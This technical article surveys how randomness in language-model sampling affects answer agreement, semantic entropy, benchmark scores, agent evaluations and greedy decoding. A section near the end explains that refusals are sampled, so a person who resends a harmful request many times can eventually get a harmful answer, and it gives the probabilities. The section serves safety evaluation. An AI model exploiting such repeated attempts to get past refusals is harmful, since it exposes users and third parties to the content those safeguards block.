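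Voting also helps newer models less. According to *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025), they reliably solve many of the older problems in a single pass, so extra samples soon stop helping and sometimes lower accuracy. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* finds that reasoning makes models wrong less often, so the set of problems that a vote could decide is 2.7 times smaller. It also finds that reasoning concentrates the remaining errors on fewer wrong answers, which makes them harder to outvote.

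The same paper tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons. Correcting for so many comparisons can hide small gains, but the result gives no reason to prefer the more complicated methods.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Anyone who counts answers has to decide when two of them are the same. This is easy for numbers and harder for sentences. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and have a language model check whether one answer implies another. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Semantic entropy is the entropy over these groups:

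SE = −Σ_c p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c. In the simpler version of the method, it is just the group's share of the samples.

As an invented example, suppose that a user asks ten times where a composer was born and gets ten differently worded sentences:

| Meaning | Answers | Share | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 6 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Graz | 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| Linz | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

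The semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. If every wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so about 2 of those bits come only from differences in phrasing. If all ten sentences named Vienna, the semantic entropy would be 0.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, though the models are long out of date. It separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that did not account for meaning. A simpler version of semantic entropy that does not use token probabilities did about as well.

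Grouping sampled answers by meaning can fail. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year, but not vice versa, so the answers ended up in different groups and the model looked uncertain.

Grouping also doesn't turn the model's probabilities into probabilities about the world. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a model that assesses patients. It gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, then 0.20 and 0.40 after a harmless rewording of the prompt. The total for urgent care is 0.60 both times. Finding out how likely the patient is to need urgent care requires comparing such totals with known cases, which gives 0.51 in Dixon's example. In practice, a rewording could also change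 the total, and samples from a single prompt can't show this.

More recent comparisons have mixed results. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), agreement between samples beat both stated confidence and a score based on token probabilities. Agreement had the best calibration error, ranking and Brier score for both models on every dataset.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports less favourable results for semantic entropy. When Llama-3.2-1B answered without reasoning, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.769 on one set of questions, compared with 0.604 for stated confidence. On another set, semantic entropy scored 0.540, which is close to chance. Its calibration error was 0.45 on the first set and 0.57 on the second, so its values could not be read as percentages even where it ranked answers well. Llama-3.2-1B is a very small model, and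 larger ones may do better.

### How much ten matching answers prove

Suppose that ten independent samples all give the same answer. If the chance of a different answer is q, the chance of ten matches in a row is (1 − q)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when q is 0.26, so with 95% confidence, all we can say is that the chance of a different answer is at most 26%. For n matching samples, the upper bound is:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

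| Matching samples | Upper bound on the chance of a different answer |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |

The bound falls below 1% after 299 matching samples. It uses only the samples for this one question. If the model is known to almost always give steady answers to similar questions, that is a further reason to expect a steady answer here.

Small samples are much better at revealing a large split between answers than at ruling out a rare alternative. In the two-route example, ten samples would all agree less than 1% of the time. But an answer with a probability of 5% would be missing from ten samples 60% of the time. Small samples also give imprecise estimates of each answer's probability. If six of ten sampled answers are "Vienna", the 95% interval for that answer's probability runs from 26% to 88%.

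The calculation also requires independent samples. A program can draw a token by adding random numbers, called Gumbel noise, to the logarithms of the probabilities and picking the token with the highest total. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) reuses this noise across responses, which makes them more alike. Roughly halving the temperature would have the same effect on similarity. Ten matching answers drawn with shared noise are therefore weaker evidence than ten matching answers drawn independently.

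### Agreement that comes from the settings

Sampling estimates the marginal answer probability under the temperature and truncation in use, so agreement can go up without any change in the model. These are the figures for the two-route example if the temperature applies to both the choice of route and the choice of answer:

| Temperature | Chance of X | Chance that ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|
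| 1 | 61% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 84% |

At a temperature of 0.1, a user would probably see ten identical answers and might conclude that the model's confidence was high. Truncation can have the same effect. With top-p set to 0.5, only route A and answer X remain, so all samples agree.

Published measurements show the same trend. *HACK* (2025) used semantic entropy to find false answers that Mistral models gave with high certainty, and found more of them at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. The paper treats this as evidence that such errors don't depend on a temperature of 1. That inference is fair, but lowering the temperature would by itself produce some of the increase.

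Changing the sampling temperature can have little effect on a practical test. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) checks whether the entropy of a model's sampled answers falls at every step of its reasoning. At a temperature of 0.3, the model was right 23.1 percentage points more often when the entropy fell at every step than when it did not. The gap was 16.6 points at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1, with no clear trend. With 300 problems, the differences between these gaps could easily be chance.

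Comparing sample counts with token probabilities can mislead users, because the two may describe different distributions. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) points out that serving software may calculate the probabilities it returns from the raw scores, before applying any temperature.

*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that raising the temperature made single samples less accurate but votes over many samples more accurate, often up to a temperature near 1. With few samples, the best temperature was lower.

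The earlier example with four reasoning paths suggests one reason. If a single draw decides between the paths, a temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales their probabilities, which makes Y more likely than X. A vote over many samples would then choose Y, although it would choose X at a temperature of 1.

### When every sample repeats the same mistake

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can be wrong in the same way every time. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change with the random seed, and they state that their method doesn't help with errors a model has learned systematically.

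In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ. They counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 had the same meaning as that answer.

Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models get larger. Tan and colleagues plot these numbers but don't state an overall rate.

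Some of these errors were probably consistent because the samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.5, and even when all 15 samples match, the model could still give a different answer up to 18% of the time. At a temperature of 1, fewer errors would have counted as self-consistent, though the trend might have been the same.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC values for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ:

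| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same probe combined with a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the self-consistent errors because Tan and colleagues selected errors whose sampled answers did not vary in meaning. Some correct answers do vary, so they can look less certain than these errors, which explains a score below 0.5. The lower scores of the other methods are more informative because the selection did not guarantee them.

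The probe did best among the methods that use only the original model. But it needs access to activations, and it must be trained on questions with known answers. When Tan and colleagues trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on SciQ, its score on self-consistent errors fell from 0.79 to 0.73.

Chen and colleagues use an internal signal that takes less compute. Before the model writes anything, they ask it whether it can answer the question and combine the probabilities of "yes" from several layers and positions. For a Phi model with 3.8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.65 on TriviaQA and 0.61 on SciQ. That may be enough to decide when to look something up, but it is too weak to show that an answer is correct. Using only the probability of "yes" at the last position and layer worked just as well on these two datasets.

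Using a second model looks more promising. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. On the other 90.4%, Llama may have answered correctly, made different errors or varied between samples.

To use this difference, Tan and colleagues give the first model's answer to a second model, train another probe on the second model's activations and average the two probes' scores. The second model doesn't have to generate anything, so the check takes much less compute than sampling from it.

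The improvement seems to come mostly from using a stronger model. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. A probe of Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874 by itself and 0.879 when combined with the original. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination gave the original model no weight. Adding a smaller model from a different family, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, also helped a little, raising the score to 0.845. A second model cannot catch an error that both models learned from the same source, so answers to such questions have to be checked against something outside the models, such as a reference work or a calculation.

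### What whole answers can't locate

Counts of finished answers don't show where in a text the outcome was decided. The 61-to-39 split in the two-route example could come from the choice of route, or from a model that always reasons the same way and chooses randomly at the last token. The two models would give the same counts, but different steps in their reasoning would need checking.

If every sampled text that starts with route A ends in answer X, a reader can suspect that the route led to the answer. But sampled texts usually differ in wording from the first sentence on, and a step that often appears with an answer may not cause it. Resampling from points inside one text can directly test whether a step affects the answer.

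### Using samples better and drawing fewer

Exact voting works poorly when correct answers rarely match, as with computer programs. Arzhantsev and colleagues developed marginal sharpening for such cases. It aims to draw each answer with a probability proportional to the K-th power of its marginal answer probability, written m(a):

p(a) ∝ m(a)^K

With K = 2, this squares the marginal answer probabilities, as in the four-path example. As K grows, the most probable answer wins almost every time, as in a large vote.

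An answer's marginal probability is its average probability over reasoning paths. The K-th power of that marginal therefore equals the product of the probabilities that K independent paths give the answer, averaged over all such groups of paths. In the simplest version, the software samples K paths and then writes a single answer shared by all of them. At each token, it multiplies the probabilities that the K paths give each candidate, rescales the products to sum to 1, and samples from the result. Because the paths share one answer, the software never has to decide whether two finished answers are the same.

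Under this rule, one very confident path can outweigh several others. Suppose that two paths give Y a probability of 0.95 and a third gives X 0.9999. A vote would choose Y, but the product for X is about 28 times the product for Y. Since final-answer confidence is often close to 1 even for wrong answers, the rule could choose a wrong answer over a correct majority.

Arzhantsev and colleagues compared the method with a single sample and with a vote. The vote and marginal sharpening each used 32 paths. These are the accuracies in percent for one sample, the vote and marginal sharpening, in that order:

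| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval+ (programs) | LiveCodeBench (programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.6 / 92.0 / 90.8 | 72.2 / 75.6 / 75.6 | 22.7 / 22.9 / 28.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.9 / 84.8 / 84.0 | 84.3 / 88.4 / 92.7 | 26.6 / 27.4 / 30.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5 / 93.2 / 92.4 | 84.0 / 85.4 / 87.8 | 29.6 / 30.9 / 34.3 |

Voting was slightly better on mathematics, while marginal sharpening was better in five of the six programming comparisons and tied in the sixth. Some gaps are small. On HumanEval+, which has 164 problems, the lead with the 8B model is four programs.

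Part of the gain over one sample may come from having more attempts that finish. These runs had a limit of 8,192 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH500 was only 29.2% with one sample and 54.2% with a vote, presumably because many runs ended before they reached an answer.

Marginal sharpening ran 12 to 38 times faster than power sampling, a method that favours complete texts with a high probability. At the longest limit, it took 3 minutes per problem instead of 115. It still takes more compute than a single answer because it needs as many reasoning paths as the vote.

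Selective sampling instead reduces the number of reasoning paths. In *Learning When to Sample* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the model completes one path, and a small neural network then judges it. For each sentence, the network receives 32 features, including the model's current confidence in its answer, the token entropy and the number of hedging words. If the path looks reliable, the software accepts its answer. Otherwise, it samples more paths, up to ten in total, and stops once they agree closely enough.

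Across five open-weight models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, this method used 71.7% fewer tokens than always sampling ten paths, and its accuracy was 0.41 percentage points lower. It used 36.6% fewer tokens than a vote that stops early once the answers agree, and its accuracy was 0.31 points lower. Both accuracy differences are smaller than their reported margins of 0.58 points.

Xiong and colleagues trained the network only on medical exam questions, and it transferred to mathematics and general knowledge. However, the threshold score for accepting an answer had to be set separately for each question set. For GPT-OSS 20B, the best threshold was 0.20 on the mathematics questions and 0.80 on MMLU, and finding each one took 500 questions with known answers. The method also requires the model's token probabilities, and Xiong and colleagues didn't test it on open-ended questions.

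When the network accepts the first answer, it avoids further sampling, but the user can't see how often other runs would have disagreed.

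## How much do answers and benchmark scores change from run to run?

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of questions that a model gets right in one run. If the model answers some of them differently in another run, the score can change too. The score normally changes less than the answers do, because newly correct answers partly offset newly wrong ones.

### Two kinds of luck in a score

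Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the n questions of a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the test could have used. Let x be the model's chance of answering a question correctly, and σ² the variance of a single answer's score around x. The variance of the average score is then:

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Var(x) is included because some questions are easier than others, so a different selection would have given a different score. E[σ²] is the variance in score between repeated answers to the same question, averaged over questions. When answers are marked right or wrong, σ² equals x(1 − x), which is zero if the model always or never gets the question right and highest, at 0.25, if it has a 50% chance of getting it right.

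Drawing K answers to each question and averaging them reduces only the second part:

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Miller gives the example of a test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions, Var(x), is then 1/12, and the average variance between answers to the same question, E[σ²], is 1/6, so two thirds of the total variance comes from the answers. Sampling two answers per question cuts the total by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. Sampling more answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires more questions.

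Someone who reruns the same test keeps the questions, so only the randomness of the answers can move the score. If the answers are independent of each other, the standard deviation between runs is:

SD = √(Σ xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)) / n

The standard deviation of a benchmark score across runs is largest when the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. For 30 questions, that maximum is 9.1 percentage points, and if the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the standard deviation is 7.5 points. For 500 questions, the maximum is 2.2 points. A figure above the maximum means that the answers in a run were not independent, that the estimate comes from too few runs, or that somebody made a mistake.

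Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. Suppose a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so its average score is 67%. Greedy decoding answers every question correctly where that chance is above 50%, which raises the score to 75%. This removes the variation between runs, but the test now measures a different system. It also makes the variance from the choice of questions five times as large, because the model now gets each question either always right or always wrong.

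Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of the luck. If both find the same questions hard, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores and partly drops out of the difference. Take 198 questions, evenly spread chances and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' chances. With one answer per question from each model, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12.9 points. With ten answers each, it can detect 6.8 points equally well. (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5, having put the variance of the difference in chances at 1/9, where these assumptions give 1/12.)

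### Thirty questions and twenty runs

Researchers often test models' mathematical reasoning on the AIME competition, which has 30 problems a year. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (another competition, with 40 problems) and MATH500. They report standard deviations in scores of 5 to 15 points between runs.

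The upper value can't be a standard deviation from independent sampling, since 30 questions allow at most 9.1 points. Even the lower value is too high for MATH500. The caption of the figure with these results gives a variation of up to 15% on AIME 2024, which may be the gap between the highest and lowest runs. Twenty runs with a standard deviation of 4 points typically span about 15 points. The paper doesn't include a table of the 20 scores, which would settle this.

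It does have a table based on ten runs per model, in which the same nine models have standard deviations between 3.2 and 7.7 points on AIME 2024. Sampling on 30 questions should produce standard deviations in this range.

Two MATH500 entries have unusually large standard deviations, though. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 51.7% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, and a trained version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 12.0% with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Each standard deviation is based on only three runs, but both are so far above the limit of 2.2 points that chance is an unlikely explanation. Something probably affected many answers in the same run. Hardware is one possible cause, because scores for the same model on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even when averaged over several runs.

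When scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 8.5 points, so a model can easily appear to gain five or ten points without having improved.

This seems to have happened in practice. Several groups trained a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters further by reinforcement learning and reported better scores. The reported gains for the three Open-RS models were 10% to 15% on several benchmarks. But when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested them over ten runs on AIME 2024, the models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the original. DeepScaleR, also trained from the DeepSeek model, averaged 37.0%, and it beat the original by 8 points on AIME 2025 as well. Each ten-run average has a standard error of about 2 points, so DeepScaleR's lead is more than sampling luck.

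Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests this small. Averaging over more runs reduces the variation from randomness in the model's answers, but not the variation from the choice of questions. If the model's chances of solving different problems are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the selection of 30 problems alone gives the score a standard deviation of 5.3 points.

### Which models and tasks vary most

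Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, drew 50 answers to every question at a temperature of 0.7. They used four models and four benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (12,187 exam questions), IFEval (541 prompts with instructions that software can check) and MuSR (756 questions about long stories).

They report the gap in points between the best and the worst single run. Their standard errors also make it possible to work out the gap that independent sampling would produce, since 50 runs typically span 4.5 standard deviations. The table gives the reported gap first and the expected one second:

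| Model | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | IFEval | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0 / 1.0 | 18.6 / 3.1 | 8.3 / 5.6 | 8.2 / 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.9 / 0.8 | 4.8 / 1.7 | 5.9 / 4.4 | 5.4 / 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3 / 1.2 | 2.3 / 2.3 | 5.9 / 4.8 | 8.3 / 7.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 1.5 / 1.5 | 3.1 / 3.0 | 5.6 / 6.3 | 8.6 / 7.2 |

Sampling explains nearly all of the difference between runs for Qwen and Ministral, but very little of it for the Llama models on the two largest benchmarks. A gap of 18.6 points on 1,319 grade-school problems would require a whole run to go wrong, perhaps because of a technical fault or a problem with extracting the answers. Zhang, Cai and Chen don't explain these gaps, so the largest one in their table is poor evidence about the randomness of language models.

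The average of x(1 − x), which can also be calculated from the standard errors, better shows which models and tasks vary most. It was highest on MuSR for every model. Ministral's value on MuSR was 0.19, about the same as if it had a 25% or 75% chance of answering each question correctly. The average was lowest on GSM8K, where it ranged from 0.02 to 0.06. Llama-3.1-70B had the lowest value of the four models on all four benchmarks. These results agree with Zhang, Cai and Chen's conclusion, based on the distributions of the chances, that larger models may reason more stably and that models behave more randomly on tasks that need harder reasoning.

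Their results also support the warning about temperature. Ministral scored 39.7% on MMLU-Pro with greedy decoding but averaged 36.3% with sampling. The benchmark has more than 12,000 questions, so a 3.4-point difference is far too large to be chance. The greedy score would have overstated the accuracy users get with sampling.

Repeated answers can also reveal faults in the test. On 18 GSM8K questions, Llama-3.1-70B was marked right at most 10% of the time, yet its answers largely agreed with each other. Zhang, Cai and Chen checked the questions by hand and found that eight had a wrong answer key or more than one valid reading.

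### When the better method loses

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) report a more recent and much larger set of repeated runs in *ReasonBENCH*, whose May 2026 revision includes newer models. They compared ten reasoning strategies on one model, GPT-4.1 Nano, ranging from answering directly to searching through many partial solutions. They also compared 12 models using a plain prompt. The six tasks include number puzzles, programming, science problems and sonnets, with 50 to 109 problems each. They normally ran each combination 30 times.

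The abstract emphasises that the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of paired runs. This figure comes from comparing two strategies on one task, HotpotQA. The higher-scoring strategy, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and actions such as looking something up. The other, Fleet of Agents, develops several lines of reasoning at once and keeps the promising ones.

Averaging several runs makes the comparison more reliable. With one run of each strategy, the worse one would score higher almost a quarter of the time. If both strategies' scores are roughly normally distributed and vary equally, winning 77% of the time means their averages are about one standard deviation apart. The better strategy would then have the higher average over five runs about 95% of the time. For the two best models on the same task, o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the single-run figure was 88%.

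### What is in the unexplained quarter?

Potatmitis and colleagues also divided the variance of the individual scores among its possible sources. They fitted the effects one after another, starting with the task and the system (a strategy or a model), then the question, then the combination of system and question. Only after that came the run and the number of tokens used:

| Source of variance | Comparing strategies | Comparing models |
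|---|---|---|
| Task, system, question and their combinations | 68.3% | 71.9% |
| Run | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Number of tokens | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Unexplained | 24.8% | 26.7% |

They conclude that rerun noise accounts for almost none of the variance, and that the factors in their design leave a quarter of it unexplained. The table doesn't support the first conclusion, because the "run" row covers only shifts shared by all the answers in a run.

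Suppose a model solves a problem in 18 of 30 runs. Based on the system and the question alone, the predicted score is 0.6 for every run, but each actual score is 1 or 0. The differences of 0.4 and −0.6 are entirely due to randomness in the answers. In any one run, the model does better than predicted on some problems and worse on others, so its overall score hardly changes from run to run.

The six tasks have 509 problems in total. If all answers were independent, that shift would put about 6/509, or 1.2%, of the answer randomness into the run effects. If that randomness makes up a quarter of the total variance, the "run" row should be about 0.3%. The actual figures, 0.6% and 1.2%, are higher, so there may be small shifts that affect whole runs. But nearly all of the answer randomness has to be in the last row, because the rows above can't account for it.

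A quarter is also a normal share of the variance to come from answer randomness. In Zhang, Cai and Chen's data, answer randomness accounts for 26% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU-Pro scores and 16% for the 70B model. The unexplained quarter is therefore probably mostly ordinary variation, where a model gets the same problem right on some attempts and wrong on others. Potatmitis and colleagues leave variation within single problems to future work, though the data from their 30 runs should be enough to measure it.

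They also tried to make scores steadier. Clearer prompts and better answer extraction raised the average score of every strategy but did not change the variation. More reasoning effort used more tokens without reliably raising scores or making them steadier. Using a larger model from the same family did help. On the number puzzles, replacing the model's own judgement of its partial solutions with a perfect check also helped.

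Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee a repeatable score. Potatmitis and colleagues tested three strategies on three tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. In two of the nine strategy-task combinations, the score was always 100% or always 0%, so there was no variation to compare. In the others, scores varied about as much at zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more. They conclude that token sampling is not the main cause of the variation, but their results don't establish this, because the causes can differ between the two temperatures. Sampling may well produce most of the variation at 0.7, while numerical differences in the serving software, or random choices built into a strategy, produce it at zero.

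### Why some models leave less to chance

Part of the difference between models goes back to their training. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how many plausible continuations a model has at a typical step. Their measure is the branching factor:

B = exp(H(text) / N)

H(text) is the entropy of the whole text, computed here with natural logarithms, and N is the text's length in tokens. A branching factor of 1 means that the model has only one possible continuation. An average entropy of 0.3 bits per token gives a branching factor of 1.23.

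Researchers compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. This later training typically made the branching factor two to five times smaller. The reduction could be much larger at the start of a reply, and in one example the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2.

At a temperature of 0.6 the differences between models were much smaller. The table shows the branching factor on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, together with the standard deviation of single answers in percentage points. (These must be averages for single questions, because the score of a whole test can't vary this much.)

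| Model | Branching factor | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 1.31 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 16.4 |
| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning | 1.23 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1.35 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.31 | 31.5 |
| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning | 1.23 | 27.1 |

Among models of the same size, those with a lower branching factor tend to give steadier answers. Yang and colleagues call it a strong predictor, but it predicts little across models of different sizes. The two DeepSeek models have the same branching factor, yet the smaller one's answers vary almost twice as much. The branching factor, like token entropy, mostly reflects wording, so this difference isn't surprising. A model's answers can also be steady because it has learned the subject well.

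Training also affects how much the sampling settings matter. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and turned off truncation, Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 78.5% to 75.9%, while the base model fell from 78.0% to 63.5%. They state that such changes move instruction-trained models by less than 10%, but in their table Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 63.0% to 50.5%, losing about a fifth of its score.

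A small intervention can apparently produce this narrower behaviour in a base model. In one experiment, the base model Llama-3-70B generated text, and a small instruction-trained model supplied a word whenever the base model's next-token prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came early in the reply, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. Yang and colleagues infer that the narrow paths already exist in the base model, and that later training mainly steers the model onto these paths with openings such as "Sure".

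The branching factor also tends to fall as a text gets longer, even when the prompt is a random string of characters. It rises again when something unexpected appears. In a small test, Yang and colleagues gave models a task, a half-finished plan, and then a message about what had happened. Messages that disrupted the plan left more plausible next steps than messages that reported normal progress, though the effect was smaller in more heavily trained models.

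### Repeated runs of agents

Unexpected differences between runs are routine for agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each result becomes part of the input for the next step, so if two runs differ in one early action, the model may receive different information from then on.

In the largest of these experiments, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs from six systems (three models, each in two software frameworks). Scores from single runs of the same system differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the variation persisted at a temperature of zero. If two versions of an agent are each measured once, an improvement of two or three points could therefore be due to chance alone.

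Other measurements show less variation. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three complete runs had standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6, and the ranking of the models didn't change. Some of that variation may come from the model that graded the results rather than from the agents. When it judged the same finished runs three times, its verdicts alone produced standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79.

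But a stable overall score can hide results that vary on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times and got a quality index of 67.28 with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Of the 32 test cases, 15 passed a formal check every time and one failed every time. The other 16, half of the test, passed in some runs and failed in others, though the paper describes them as a small set of unstable cases.

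A user who needs one particular job done cares about the single task. Two measures are common for this. For a task that an agent completes with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k) are:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Two agents can have the same average score of 50% but differ in how consistently they complete each task. Suppose the first completes half of the tasks every time and never completes the rest. The share of tasks it completes at least once in k attempts and the share it completes every time are then both 50% for any k. If the second has a 50% chance on every task, then in three attempts at each, it completes 87.5% of the tasks at least once but only 12.5% every time.

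*ORAgentBench* (2026), a test with planning and optimisation problems, has an agent that is closer to the second kind. It ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on each task:

| Difficulty | Solved at least once | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| Medium | 18 of 41 | 6 of 41 |
| Hard | 11 of 34 | 1 of 34 |

The agent solved 44% of the tasks at least once and 13% every time. On the hard tasks, success in one run does little to predict success in the next.

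An agent's score on a single task can vary widely from run to run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which has agents do office work in business software, gives the example of an expense claim. A Qwen agent scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while a Gemini agent scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A comparison based on a single run could therefore put either agent far ahead.

Stronger models seem to be steadier here as well. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran agents three times on finding the root cause of a failure. With Luna, the weaker of two models, one agent solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases in its three runs. Each agent using Luna solved between 32% and 36% of the cases in some runs but not all. With Sol, the stronger model, that share was only 7% to 8%. The share of cases that an agent solved at least once was just 2 to 7 points higher with Sol than with Luna, so Sol's main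 advantage was solving far more consistently the cases that Luna could also solve.

The formula for the standard deviation between runs assumes that answers are independent, but an agent's answers can depend on one another. Some web agents keep notes or learned skills from one task to the next, so an early failure can affect many later tasks. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) warns that one run gives an especially incomplete estimate for such agents. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) extends the variance split to agent tests by grouping results into scenarios, tasks within a scenario and repeated attempts at each task.

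### What one passed safety test shows

Models also sample refusals token by token. If a model has some probability of complying with a harmful request, it will refuse in some runs and comply in others. Changing only the seed can turn a refusal into compliance, or the reverse.

A single refusal therefore shows little more than that the model can refuse. By the bound for matching samples, the chance of compliance could still be as high as 95%, and lowering this limit to 5% takes 59 refusals in a row.

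Testers usually send many different requests once each. If a model refuses all 300 requests in such a test, its average rate of compliance with requests like these is probably below 1%. But the test provides little information about any particular request, because even if the model complied with one of them half the time, it would still have a 50% chance of refusing that request in a single try.

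People who want a harmful answer can keep asking. If the chance of compliance is 2% per attempt, 50 independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The relevant measure for an attacker is therefore pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, with a harmful answer counted as a success.

Test results also depend on the sampling settings. A test that uses greedy decoding or a low temperature mostly shows the model's most likely reply. If the model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time at its normal temperature, such a test may record a refusal every time, while one in ten users who make the request gets a harmful answer.

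## Does always choosing the likeliest token remove the randomness?

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, but the same question can still get different text because rounding errors can change which token has the highest probability. An answer may also repeat exactly only because greedy decoding never tries the alternatives, so repetition doesn't show that the model is confident in it.

### Why the order of addition matters

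Computers keep a limited number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on its order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that the result has no digits left to store it, and the 0.1 is lost. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

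A language model adds up thousands of products to compute each token's score. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps only two to three significant decimal digits. For scores between 16 and 32, neighbouring numbers are 0.125 apart in BF16, 0.016 apart in FP16 (another 16-bit format) and about 0.000002 apart in FP32 (a 32-bit format). Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found the same ratios in the rounding noise of real models, which was 8 times larger in BF16 than in FP16 and 8,192 times larger in FP16 than in FP32.

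If two tokens share all the probability and their scores differ by 0.125, one has 53% and the other 47%. A rounding difference of one or two steps can then put the less likely token first. If the leading token has 99%, their scores differ by about 4.6, and a rounding difference that small can't change which token is first.

### How other people's requests change the text

Servers process requests from many users together in batches for speed. On a graphics processor (GPU), small programs called kernels divide the arithmetic among many cores. With a large batch, one core can compute a whole sum, but when the batch is too small to keep all the cores busy, the kernel may split a sum among several cores and combine the partial results. This adds the same numbers in a different order, so a user's text can depend on how busy the server is.

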